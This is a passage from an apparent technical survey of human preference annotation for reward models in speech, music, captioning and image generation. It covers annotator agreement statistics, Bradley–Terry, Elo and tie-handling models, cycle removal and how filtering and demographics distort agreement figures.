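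Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on English to the annotators, most of whom were native Mandarin speakers. But the gap appears only when ties are excluded. With ties included, agreement on Chinese and English was almost the same, so annotators must have used ties differently in the two languages. They may have agreed more often that two English clips sounded equally natural, either because the clips were closer in quality or because small differences are harder to hear in a second language.

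If many words in one clip were garbled, annotators tended to prefer the other clip, whatever its intonation. The researchers therefore used speech recognition to estimate the share of wrong words in each clip and removed pairs whose shares differed by 12 percentage points or more. This reduced the number of pairs with a winner from 79,000 to 44,000.

Other projects, such as *SpeechCritic* (2026), do not allow an overall tie. Its listeners hear an English sentence and two spoken versions of it in Japanese or Spanish, then choose the better version. They can declare ties on separate questions about the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. Among pairs with three listeners, all three made the same overall choice on 59% of the Japanese pairs and 47% of the Spanish ones, compared with 25% for random answers. This works out to raw agreement between two listeners of about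 73% and 65%. If the two options were equally common, kappa would be about 0.45 and 0.29.

Narrower questions can produce more agreement if people can hear the answer. In *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked six people which of two recordings better fitted an instruction, such as to whisper or to stress a particular word. Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 over 250 pairs, but only 0.365 for pairs about the speaker's age. Every pair had a known answer, which could be a tie, but people gave it for only 53% of the pairs about age, compared with 91% of those about speaking rate.

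*MSI-Bench* (2026) used pass/fail questions about voice assistants' responses. Annotators agreed on 79.3% of answers, with a kappa of 0.56. They could see an AI judge's written evidence while answering, which may have made their answers more alike.

### Which song people prefer

Judgments of music depend both on faults that almost everyone can hear and on personal taste. Ma, Xia and colleagues asked annotators which clip in each pair was better music and which fitted the instructions better. The instructions could include a description, lyrics and a reference recording. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons.

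On 492 pairs that more than one person judged, annotators agreed 72.4% of the time about musical quality (Krippendorff's alpha 0.45) and 69.1% of the time about how well the music followed the instructions (alpha 0.38). The researchers suggest that quality is more intuitive to judge, while checking an instruction can take specialist knowledge, such as what makes a piece baroque. But the difference is only about three percentage points, so it could be chance. For edited images, people agreed more about the instruction than about quality.

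Other annotators relabelled the 500 pairs in the test set and matched the original labels on about 75% of pairs for both questions, with an alpha of 0.50. A reward model that scored far above 75% on this set might be learning the habits of the original annotators.

In 82% of votes, the same clip won on both questions. Better generators may be better at both, but annotators may also have let their overall impression decide both answers. Because the prompt can influence judgments of sound, *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) hid it from the crowdworkers who labeled its MusicPrefs dataset and asked them only about sound quality and musicality. They chose a tie in 25% of answers about sound quality and 19% of answers about musicality.

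The MusicPrefs researchers measured agreement by having two more annotators label 126 of the 2,520 pairs. A majority agreed on 76% of these pairs for sound quality and 88% for musicality, but three people choosing among three answers will often produce a majority by chance. If a majority means any two matching answers, including two ties, random answers at the reported tie rates would produce one about 79% of the time for sound quality and 81% for musicality, assuming the two clips were otherwise chosen equally often. On that reading, the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict on sound quality and only a little more on musicality.

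*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) compared 12 generators and a set of real recordings on 100 descriptions. This gives 78 possible pairs per description, or 7,800 in total. Each pair had two questions, one about preference and one about fit to the description. Each participant answered six questions, so getting one answer to every question required 2,600 completed surveys. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that the real recordings won only about 59% of their comparisons in this dataset.

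In Music Arena, as in Pick-a-Pic, the person who writes the prompt also chooses the winner. Users can vote for either track, call a tie or say both are bad. After voting, they can download the track they preferred, which gives them a reason to pick a winner even when they have no strong preference. Ma, Xia and colleagues removed ties, "both bad" votes and failed generations from 2,800 Music Arena records, which left 1,340.

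Only one user votes on each pair, so the votes alone cannot show how much people agree. Two of the TuneJury researchers judged 30 of the pairs without seeing the votes. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs (87%), but one agreed with the user on only 19 (63%) and the other on 21 (70%). The users may have wanted something that the prompt did not fully express, as in Pick-a-Pic, or some may have voted after a few seconds. Thirty pairs are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that agreement between experts does not imply agreement with users.

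### Captions for sounds

In audio captioning, a model describes a recording in words. The annotator hears one clip and reads two descriptions of it, so they don't have to remember one sound while listening to another. Deciding how much detail a caption should have is still hard, because "a musical instrument is playing" and "a piano plays while a clock ticks" may both be true of the same clip.

Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, asked people to compare captions from a model before and after preference training. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.445 and 0.435 on two groups of clips from a public dataset, and 0.406 and 0.417 on two groups of in-house clips. The in-house groups had only 30 clips each, so the differences between the four values mean little.

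Hegde and colleagues trained their reward model using two older sets of about 1,750 judgments each, keeping only the cases where all four annotators agreed. This left 1,473 and 1,555 judgments, more than 80% of each set. Four people could not agree that often with a kappa of only about 0.44 if they chose each option equally often. The older pairs were probably easier than the pairs of captions from two versions of one model, which were often similar. They made some training pairs easier still by setting a real caption against one from an unrelated clip. Such pairs teach a reward model to notice a wrong description but not to choose between two plausible ones.

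### Keeping only large differences

Developers can also select pairs by the size of the difference between ratings. *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that changes the emotion or speaking style of a recording and can also read text aloud. Annotators rated 20 versions of each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, prosody and naturalness, and the developers kept a pair only if its two ratings were more than 3 points apart. With whole-number ratings, only a 5 paired with a 1 qualifies. If the 20 versions were spread evenly over the five ratings, 16 of the 190 possible pairs would qualify.

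For changes of emotion and style, an AI model scored the outputs from 1 to 10, and the developers kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 8 points. If the scores were whole numbers, each of these pairs had one output scored 10 and one scored 1.

This rule is much stricter than the one for LongCat-Image, where a 4 could be paired with a 2. It makes the labels more reliable, because a careless annotator might confuse a 3 with a 4 but would seldom confuse a 5 with a 1. It also makes the labels easier to predict. The TuneJury reward model picked the winner in 91% of test pairs made from the musicians' ratings, which had to differ by at least half a point. It did so in only 67% of pairs from the 7,800-pair music study and its questions about descriptions, which had no such filter. Like the confidence filter for HPDv3, a large minimum gap also removes close choices.

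## Turning comparisons into scores

A preference label covers only the two outputs that someone compared. To score a new image or rank ten songs, developers have to turn many labels into one number per output. Most use the Bradley–Terry model or an extension of it. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every output a positive strength and assumes that people choose between two outputs in proportion to their strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, people choose A 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. An output's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, so for scores a and b:

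P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To train a reward model, developers calculate a loss for each label and adjust the model to reduce it:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

If the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the loser winning, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. Surprising labels therefore change the scores most, whether they are informative or mistaken.

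If people choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If they choose A all 100 times, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

### What the scores mean and what the model assumes

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. In a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 average −0.24 and images from the generator Kolors average 10.55. The negative score does not mean that people dislike the Stable Diffusion images.

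If no comparison crosses prompts, a developer could also add 5 points to every cat image's score and none to the dog images' scores without changing the loss. Cross-prompt pairs like those of Lian and colleagues, or anchors with known ratings, prevent this.

The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. Suppose half of all people strongly prefer a vivid picture and the other half strongly prefer a muted one. The best fit gives both pictures the same score, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

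It also assumes that choices are consistent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. It also assumes that random errors in different labels are independent. Pick-a-Pic violates this assumption because one user's fondness for a winning image can affect several labels in a row.

Some reward models don't give an output a fixed score. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained one that reads all the candidate answers to a question together and then scores them. Its loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to a choice among several answers by putting all their strengths in the denominator. Compared with scoring each answer alone, scoring the answers together raised average accuracy on six tests from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. The drawback is that an answer's score can change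 when the other candidates change.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, uses the same curve on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one point of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points. After each comparison, both ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating changes. Suppose K is 32, A has 1,100 points and B has 1,000. A's expected result is 0.64, so A's rating rises by 11.5 points after a win and falls by 20.5 after a loss or 4.5 after a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

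Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, because recent results count more. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a finished image generator does not change between votes. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once gives scores that do not depend on their order.

Quick updates are still useful for deciding which pair to show next. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used them this way to score the emotions in 2,141 videos, and periodically recalculated all the scores together. Half of the comparisons paired videos with similar but uncertain scores, since a comparison with a predictable winner yields little information. Another 30% used videos with fixed scores as anchors, and the remaining 20% paired videos at different levels to keep the scale from splitting into separate pieces.

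### Adding ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 with a number θ (theta) that controls how common ties are:

P(A wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ exp(b))

P(B wins) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ exp(a))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Liu and colleagues set θ to 5 for their video reward model. Two videos with equal scores then have a two-thirds chance of a tie and a one-sixth chance of a win for each side:

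| Score gap | A wins, Bradley–Terry | A wins, θ = 5 | Tie, θ = 5 | B wins, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 19% | 1% |

In the paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the formula for A has θ in front of exp(a) instead of exp(b). This appears to be a misprint, because it would limit A's chance to 20%, however much better A was. Gao and colleagues use an equivalent of the standard form above.

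In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson proposed another extension, which gives a tie its own strength, proportional to the square root of the product of the two outputs' strengths. Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, A beats B as often as in the Bradley–Terry model, or 73% of the time at a gap of 1. In the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 5, A wins 84% of these comparisons. Ties also become rare more slowly in Davidson's model as the gap grows. If both models give a two-thirds chance of a tie at equal scores, the chance at a gap of 3 is 46% in Davidson's model and 19% in Rao and Kupper's. Scores from the two models are therefore not interchangeable.

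### Where modelling ties helps

The annotators for Liu, Liu and colleagues both rated and compared the videos, so the researchers could train reward models on either kind of judgment and compare them fairly. The table gives accuracy on videos from newer generators:

| Trained on | Overall, ties left out | Visual quality, ties counted | Motion, ties counted | Fit to prompt, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
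| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 70.2% | 54.2% | 61.2% | 52.6% |
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry | 72.6% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Pairs, Rao–Kupper | 73.4% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 53.6% |

Modelling ties helped most on visual quality and motion, and only when the test included ties. On motion, labelling every pair a tie would have been right about 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry version was right 59.4% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing about which pairs were ties. It often gave tied videos very different scores. The Rao–Kupper version gave most of them similar scores, so score gaps below a set threshold can be counted as ties. The researchers chose the best threshold for each reward model on the test data itself, so all the figures with ties are somewhat inflated.

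Accuracy in picking winners hardly changed. With ties excluded, the Rao–Kupper version was slightly less accurate than the Bradley–Terry version on visual quality (76.3% against 77.1%) and motion (72.4% against 73.5%). On a second test, with clips of about two seconds from mostly older generators, all three versions scored about 71%.

Recognising ties still matters in training, because the generator often produces several videos of about equal quality. If the reward model scores them very differently, it rewards the generator for chance differences.

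An overall tie can also hide differences that cancel out. If one edited image follows the instruction better and the other looks better, Wu, Jiang and colleagues replace the tie with two opposing labels, one with each image as the winner. They report that this makes training smoother. But their loss compares the images' combined scores, and the loss on two opposing labels is lowest when those scores are equal. The labels therefore train the model to score the images equally and give it no information about which image won on which criterion.

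*R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats ties on each criterion separately. If two edits have the same label for preserving the background, a penalty pulls their predicted background scores together, even when one edit is better overall. The penalty is weaker when the labels are less reliable. For example, with estimated reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its weight is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

### Cycles

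If A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no set of scores can agree with all three labels. With one label for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three outputs equal scores. Some researchers instead delete labels until no such cycles remain.

Yang and colleagues did this to build a test for reward models. They used about 94,000 judgments by 1,116 crowdworkers, who compared 19 AI models' written answers to 497 questions about videos. The researchers combined the judgments into a graph in which each edge points from a preferred answer to a rejected one. They then removed 12,962 of the graph's 57,998 edges (22%) to eliminate cycles.

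They took the method from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. Finding the smallest set of edges to remove is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large graph, so the researchers use a shortcut. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which applies the same idea to labels from AI judges, describes the steps:

1. Put any answer that has not lost to a remaining answer at the front of the order.
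2. Put any answer that has not beaten a remaining answer at the back.
3. If there are no such answers, take the one with the most wins minus losses next.

Once the order is complete, the method deletes every edge that contradicts it, which can remove more edges than necessary. With only 19 answers per question, a computer could find the best order by working through all 524,288 subsets of the answers.

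The 22% is not an error rate, because the method never deletes wrong labels that create no cycle. If coin flips decided every comparison among three outputs, only two of the eight possible results would be cycles, and deleting one label would break either. The method would therefore delete only 8% of the labels on average, although all of them are random. With more outputs, it would delete a larger share.

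Whether the deleted edges were noise depends on whether the answers had a true order. Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability, but they assume that one exists and that each label is reversed independently with a probability below 50%. If 30% of labels were reversed, their formula would also require about 440 labels per pair of answers to guarantee the right order of 19 answers with 95% probability. The formula is cautious, so far fewer might be enough in practice, but Yang and colleagues had only about 1.1 judgments per pair, too few for the guarantee to apply.

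Cycles can also appear when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people rank three pictures as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Three annotators can each be consistent even though two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Deleting any one of these majority labels produces a ranking, but it discards the sincere opinion of two people and gives a false impression of consensus.

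The video data probably contain both errors and real disagreement. Many of the questions ask what happened in a video and have a right answer, so errors are likely to make up a larger share than they would for paintings. Showing the same pair to the same people twice would help separate errors from disagreement. Someone who changes their answer made a mistake or had no clear preference, while two people who each repeat opposite answers really disagree. Cycles within one person's choices can be rare, as they were among the experts who compared Chinese paintings.

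AI judges produce cycles too. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each task, and its choices contained at least one cycle in 64% of programming tasks and 38% of mathematics tasks. Most of the labels could still be right, since reversing a single label can create a cycle. When the researchers used three small judges to select the best answer, removing cycles raised the average result on five tests from 54.9% to 56.1%. Most of these tests have checkable answers, so assuming a true order is more reasonable here than for matters of taste.

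### Scores with uncertainty

The ordinary loss treats every label as equally trustworthy. Ma and colleagues tried to make their reward model, HPSv3, less sensitive to wrong labels by having it predict an average score and an uncertainty for each image, which together describe a bell curve of possible scores. To compare two images, the model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over their possible scores.

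Uncertainty in the scores moves the prediction towards 50%. If two images' average scores differ by 2 points and there is no uncertainty, the higher-scoring image has an 88% chance of winning. The chance falls to about 82% if each score has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 67% if the standard deviation is 3. When a label contradicts the predicted order, the model can therefore reduce its loss by increasing the standard deviations, without reversing the order.

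The gains over the ordinary loss were small. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, from 66.1% to 66.8% on ImageReward, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 85.3% to 85.4% on HPDv2. Using a base model with 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion made far more difference, adding 10.6 points on HPDv3.

One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues had already removed low-confidence pairs from their new annotations, which left few disputed labels for the method to learn from. The largest gain was on Pick-a-Pic, where each label comes from a single user. The method also assigns uncertainty to each image rather than to each pair, so it cannot show that people disagree about one comparison but agree about all the others.

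### Keeping good outputs close together

A reward model can rank good outputs above bad ones and still be harmful to train a generator on. Lian and colleagues, who labeled videos as pass or fail, point out that the ordinary loss widens the gap between passes and fails but doesn't limit the differences in score among the passes. One passing video may score far above the others because of an irrelevant feature, and a generator trained on the scores will learn to produce that feature.

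Their win-tie loss adds pairs of two passing videos and treats them as ties:

loss for two passes = −½ log P(first beats second) − ½ log P(second beats first)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 and to 2.02 at a gap of 4. The researchers trained on 350,000 pairs of a pass and a fail and 150,000 pairs of two passes, but no pairs of two fails.

The effect on the generator comes from the way it trains on groups of outputs. The weight of each video is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take an invented group of eight videos, of which four fail and four pass:

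| | Four fails | Three ordinary passes | Top pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with an extreme value | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Weight in training | −0.77 | 0.26 | 2.32 |
| Scores closer together | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight in training | −0.99 | 0.87 | 1.34 |

With the extreme score, the generator learns mostly from one video. With the passes closer together, it learns from all four.

Lian and colleagues tested the loss by training the video generator HunyuanVideo with different reward models. They measured the results with an automatic test of how well the videos depict people and with the motion score of the reward model by Liu, Liu and colleagues:

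| Loss used for the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Depiction of people | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Rao–Kupper, with pairs of two fails as ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Win-tie | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The three reward models were almost equally accurate, but the win-tie version improved the generator's depiction of people about twice as much as the Bradley–Terry version did. About four fifths of that advantage came from keeping a person's identity stable throughout the video, while the anatomy score hardly changed. The win-tie loss also beat Bradley–Terry with a different reward model design. Both measures are automatic, so the results would be stronger with human votes.

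The weak result for Rao–Kupper does not contradict the findings of Liu, Liu and colleagues, whose annotators watched both videos before declaring a tie. Lian and colleagues instead inferred ties from separate labels, including ties between failed videos that nobody had compared.

The win-tie loss may become less useful as the generator improves. Once nearly every video in a group passes, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small score differences that remain. Halving every score gap in such a group would not change the training weights, so the loss can help there only if it moves the extreme scores proportionally closer to the group's average than the others.

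## What agreement figures fail to show

An agreement figure can change a great deal if researchers choose different pairs to compare, recruit different annotators or store the answers differently, even when the annotators are just as careful. It also doesn't show whether the answers people agreed on were right.

### Keeping the pairs people agree on

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set for reward models and AI judges, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, writing answers that mix text with images, and solving visual problems. For the first three tasks, the researchers filtered the pairs twice.

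In the first filter, nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, giving 18 answers. The researchers discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the answers matched, which meant at least 17 of the 18. A pair could therefore stay in because two judges changed their answers when the order changed.

In the second filter, three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, judged each of about 5,900 pairs without knowing which model had made which output. They chose one of six answers, from "B is significantly better" (1) to "A is significantly better" (6), with 3 and 4 for people who were unsure or saw a negligible difference. Hu and colleagues call this a seven-point scale, but they list six answers, and their cut-offs fit a scale from 1 to 6. They dropped a pair if two ratings were more than 4 points apart, if the average rating was between 3 and 4, or if the majority vote was a tie,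 which left about half the pairs.

These rules remove most split votes. If two people find A marginally better (5) and one finds B marginally better (2), the average is exactly 4 and the pair is dropped. If two find A significantly better and one finds B significantly better, the ratings are 5 points apart and the pair is also dropped. A two-to-one split between A and B survives only if the dissenter's preference is marginal and at least one of the other two finds their choice significantly better.

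Agreement was 95.6% on the pairs that remained, excluding ties. The three votes were also not fully independent, because the company that supplied the annotators flagged disagreements and its reviewers changed some of the answers.

Filtering by agreement can make even random labels look reliable. If three people choose by flipping coins, they all agree on 25% of pairs, and a researcher who keeps only those pairs can report 100% agreement. If each person instead finds the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three agree on 52% of pairs, and 98.5% of those shared answers are right. Agreement after filtering is 100% in both cases, so the share of pairs kept is more informative. The filter for Multimodal RewardBench 2 probably left cleaner labels, which a test set needs, but the 95.6% agreement figure depends on the filter as much as on the annotators.

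Hu and colleagues report that the best AI judge matched 74% to 80% of the labels, depending on the task, while humans matched "more than 90%". For the first three tasks, they kept only pairs on which AI judges had disagreed and people had agreed, which lowers the AI score and raises the human one. The human figure also comes from the people whose votes set the labels. People may still be better than the AI judges, but the size of the gap is unknown. A fairer test would have new annotators judge the same pairs.

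*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) selected images in the opposite way. It took 1,000 images from a public collection of over 6,000 that people had submitted as unsafe. Each image already had six verdicts: the submitter's, which was always "unsafe", and five from raters trained in safety policy. Images with a three-to-three split were given priority. When 637 new people rated how harmful the selected images were, the reliability of their ratings was only 0.24. A random sample from the same collection would probably have produced a higher figure.

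### Close pairs

Agreement also depends on how similar the two outputs are in quality. For the HPDv2 test set, ten people ranked every group of images under the same instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65.2% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.4. Wu, Hao and colleagues found the same pattern across all 45 combinations of image sources.

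Five of the ten sources also supply the training set: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2 and real photographs. The other five are generators that appear only in the test set. Averaging the 45 figures by group gives this table:

| Images compared | Average agreement | Kappa if both answers are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Both from training sources | 66% | 0.33 |
| Both from test-only generators | 72% | 0.43 |
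| One from each group | 85% | 0.70 |

On the scale of Landis and Koch, the same annotators would have fair, moderate or substantial agreement depending on which pairs they received.

The first row is the most relevant to anyone who trains on HPDv2. Agreement in the training set cannot be measured directly, because each group of images has only one annotator. The first row's 66% is probably a better estimate of it than the test set's average of about 78%, because the training set contains only the sources in that row.

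Reinforcement learning also depends most on close pairs, where a reward model compares several outputs of the same generator. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, both outputs come from the same model in 57% of pairs, and AI judges matched the labels less often on these pairs than on the rest in all three generation tasks.

As generators improve and become more alike, agreement can fall without any change in the annotators. Agreement figures from two projects can show whose annotators are more consistent only if both groups judged the same pairs.

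### Storing the position instead of the choice

Suppose ten people hear two recordings and all prefer recording X. Five of them heard X first and five heard it second. If the database stores only whether each person chose the "first" or "second" recording, it contains five labels of each kind. Only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of listeners, or 44%, have matching labels. Over many such items, Krippendorff's alpha would be about −0.11, although the listeners agreed completely.

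This probably explains the near-zero alphas that Broukhim and colleagues calculated from position codes. They attribute the low values to the varied order, but also suggest that people's bias towards the second answer increased disagreement. That bias was much smaller than the typical gap between the two ratings, so it can't explain alphas near zero. The same people's ratings, which apply to an answer whatever its position, had an alpha of 0.315 for speech and 0.228 for text.

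The opposite mistake makes agreement look too high. Suppose the order of the two outputs varies from pair to pair but is the same for every annotator. The annotators pay no attention and click on the first output 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs. If the database stores which output they chose, A and B are equally common and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. These labels contain no preferences, but their kappa is close to those of real experts comparing paintings.

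Developers can avoid both problems by shuffling the order of the outputs separately for each annotator and storing the chosen output and its position. A habit of clicking on the first output then lowers agreement, and developers can measure that habit from the stored positions.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A high agreement figure doesn't show that annotators are right. Suppose two captions describe the same photograph, and the more detailed one gets the time on a clock wrong. If one annotator in ten checks the clock and picks the other caption, while the rest prefer the detailed one, two annotators chosen at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. They would agree just as often if nine in ten had picked the correct caption.

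Adding annotators would make the majority vote more likely to pick the false caption, from 97% of the time with three annotators to 99.9% with nine.

Researchers can detect shared errors only if they know the right answer from another source. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, one image in each pair had a known mistake, and the human majority failed to pick the correct image in 18% of pairs of objects. A developer can run a similar test by changing one detail in a sample of outputs and counting how many annotators notice.

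Annotators can also agree for a poor reason. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher, so some of their agreement may have come from a shared preference for length.

Agreement between people and software does not guarantee that an image is safe either. Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority vote of the policy raters with the labels from two automated safety classifiers. All three called 307 of the 450 images in the bias category safe. That category covers stereotypes and hateful content, and the 637 new raters found harm in many of the images that the policy raters or the classifiers had passed. The policy raters and classifiers may have missed the same problems because they applied similar definitions of harm. But whether an image is harmful has no agreed correct answer, so this could also be a difference of opinion. The researchers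 did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

### Taste and background

People can also disagree because they see the same picture differently. To study this, Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each image.

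The differences between broad groups were real but small. When a woman and a man rated how harmful an image was to themselves, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest such probability between ethnic groups was 0.57, for Black and White raters, and the largest between generations was only 0.503. When people estimated how harmful others would find the image, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

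Narrower demographic groups sometimes agreed more among themselves. Black raters from Generation Z had the highest ratio of any group, agreeing with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. But overall reliability was so low that they still disagreed a lot. If their agreement with outsiders was about 0.24, their agreement with one another was only about 0.33. A rater's gender, age and ethnicity therefore predict only a small part of their answer.

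Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. The researchers simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. In the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 5% to 6% of the category) that the other panels passed as safe. A company that hires five reviewers without considering their backgrounds could miss these images, even if the five agree closely.

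Annotators from the same country also often disagree. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests whether generated images meet people's cultural expectations, found agreement (alpha) of only 0.24 to 0.42 within individual countries. Average scores also differed by gender and age.

*Back to the Communities* (2025) gives an example of what agreement figures leave out. Three people judged a picture a model generated for the prompt "a person in Nigeria". The two men said it was not demeaning and rated their satisfaction at 4 and 5 out of 5. The third, a 40-year-old woman, called it demeaning and rated her satisfaction at 2. The majority label, "not demeaning", does not show that the only woman of the three disagreed.

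Similar ratings can still hide complaints. Irish participants in the same project reported fairly positive feelings about pictures of Irish families, but their comments were less positive. One complaint was that many of these pictures included alcoholic drinks.

People agree much more when they only describe what they see than when they judge whether it is good or harmful. For *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators answered descriptive questions about 1,200 generated images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. High agreement on what a picture shows is therefore weak evidence that people will agree in their judgments of it.

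High agreement among annotators also doesn't prove that people with different backgrounds would share their preferences. Of HPDv3's annotators, 89% were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage because such people know current trends, and describe the result as the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Only seven of the 57 contractors for HPDv2 were in the oldest age group, 35 or above. Neither group's agreement shows whether a 60-year-old would choose the same images.

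### Criteria nobody wrote down

Two annotators may agree about every feature of two images and still choose different winners. Suppose everyone agrees that image A is prettier and image B fits the prompt better, and 60% of them care more about fit while the rest care more about looks. Two annotators picked at random would then choose the same winner only 52% of the time. If the question had asked about only one of these criteria, they would have agreed every time.

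Jin and colleagues used written criteria to remove this kind of disagreement. An annotator looked at two outputs and wrote specific criteria for comparing them. For two portraits of an owl-like character, for example, one criterion was a balanced, symmetrical face. Three annotators then chose a winner or a tie on each criterion separately. Pairs of generated images had 7.6 criteria on average and as many as 10, while pairs of edited images had only 2.

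Written criteria did not remove every disagreement. The researchers discarded 23% of their records because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree on a winner. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, high for preference data and just above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, but the researchers do not say whether they calculated it before or after removing the disputed records. The annotators were three doctoral students in computer science who had worked on the project, so they probably shared an understanding of the criteria that outsiders would lack.

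Criteria also make labels harder to predict from a general impression of quality. Jin and colleagues first asked AI judges which output they preferred without giving them a criterion. When the criterion favoured the output a judge had not preferred, accuracy fell by 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A dataset with only overall preferences would not have revealed this weakness.

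### Majority labels or all the answers

When several people judge an item, most developers reduce their answers to a majority label. This works well for questions of fact. If one annotator in five misreads a shop sign, the majority label will usually still be correct.

A developer often needs a single answer anyway, for example to decide whether to block an image. Rastogi and colleagues argue against treating one answer as the truth about harm, but they reduced each image's ratings to the most common score when they tested the safety classifiers.

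The spread of answers is also unreliable when only a few people answer. If 70% of the public prefers image A to image B, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick A 34% of the time. A developer who treated that result as a precise measure of public opinion would conclude that nobody prefers B.

A majority label is the same whether annotators vote six to five or eleven to zero. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model trained on all the votes from a six-to-five split learns to score the two outputs only about 0.2 points apart. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss keeps pushing the scores further apart, as it would after a unanimous vote.

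Li and colleagues, who asked people which of two pairs of words or images were more alike, make a case for keeping the spread. They found that unanimous answers became rarer as they collected more labels:

| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 161 | 52.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 53 | 28.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 110 | 13.6% |
| 11 or more | 75 | 0% |

The researchers see this as evidence of real differences in how people judge similarity. But unanimity has to become rarer as a group grows, even if the split of opinion stays the same. If 80% of people favour one option, two people agree 68% of the time, while eleven people all agree 9% of the time.

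They also report that 75.7% of these comparisons had a majority. That is weak evidence of consensus, because when an odd number of people choose between two options, one option always gets a majority. Of the 97 comparisons without a majority, 76 had only two labels.

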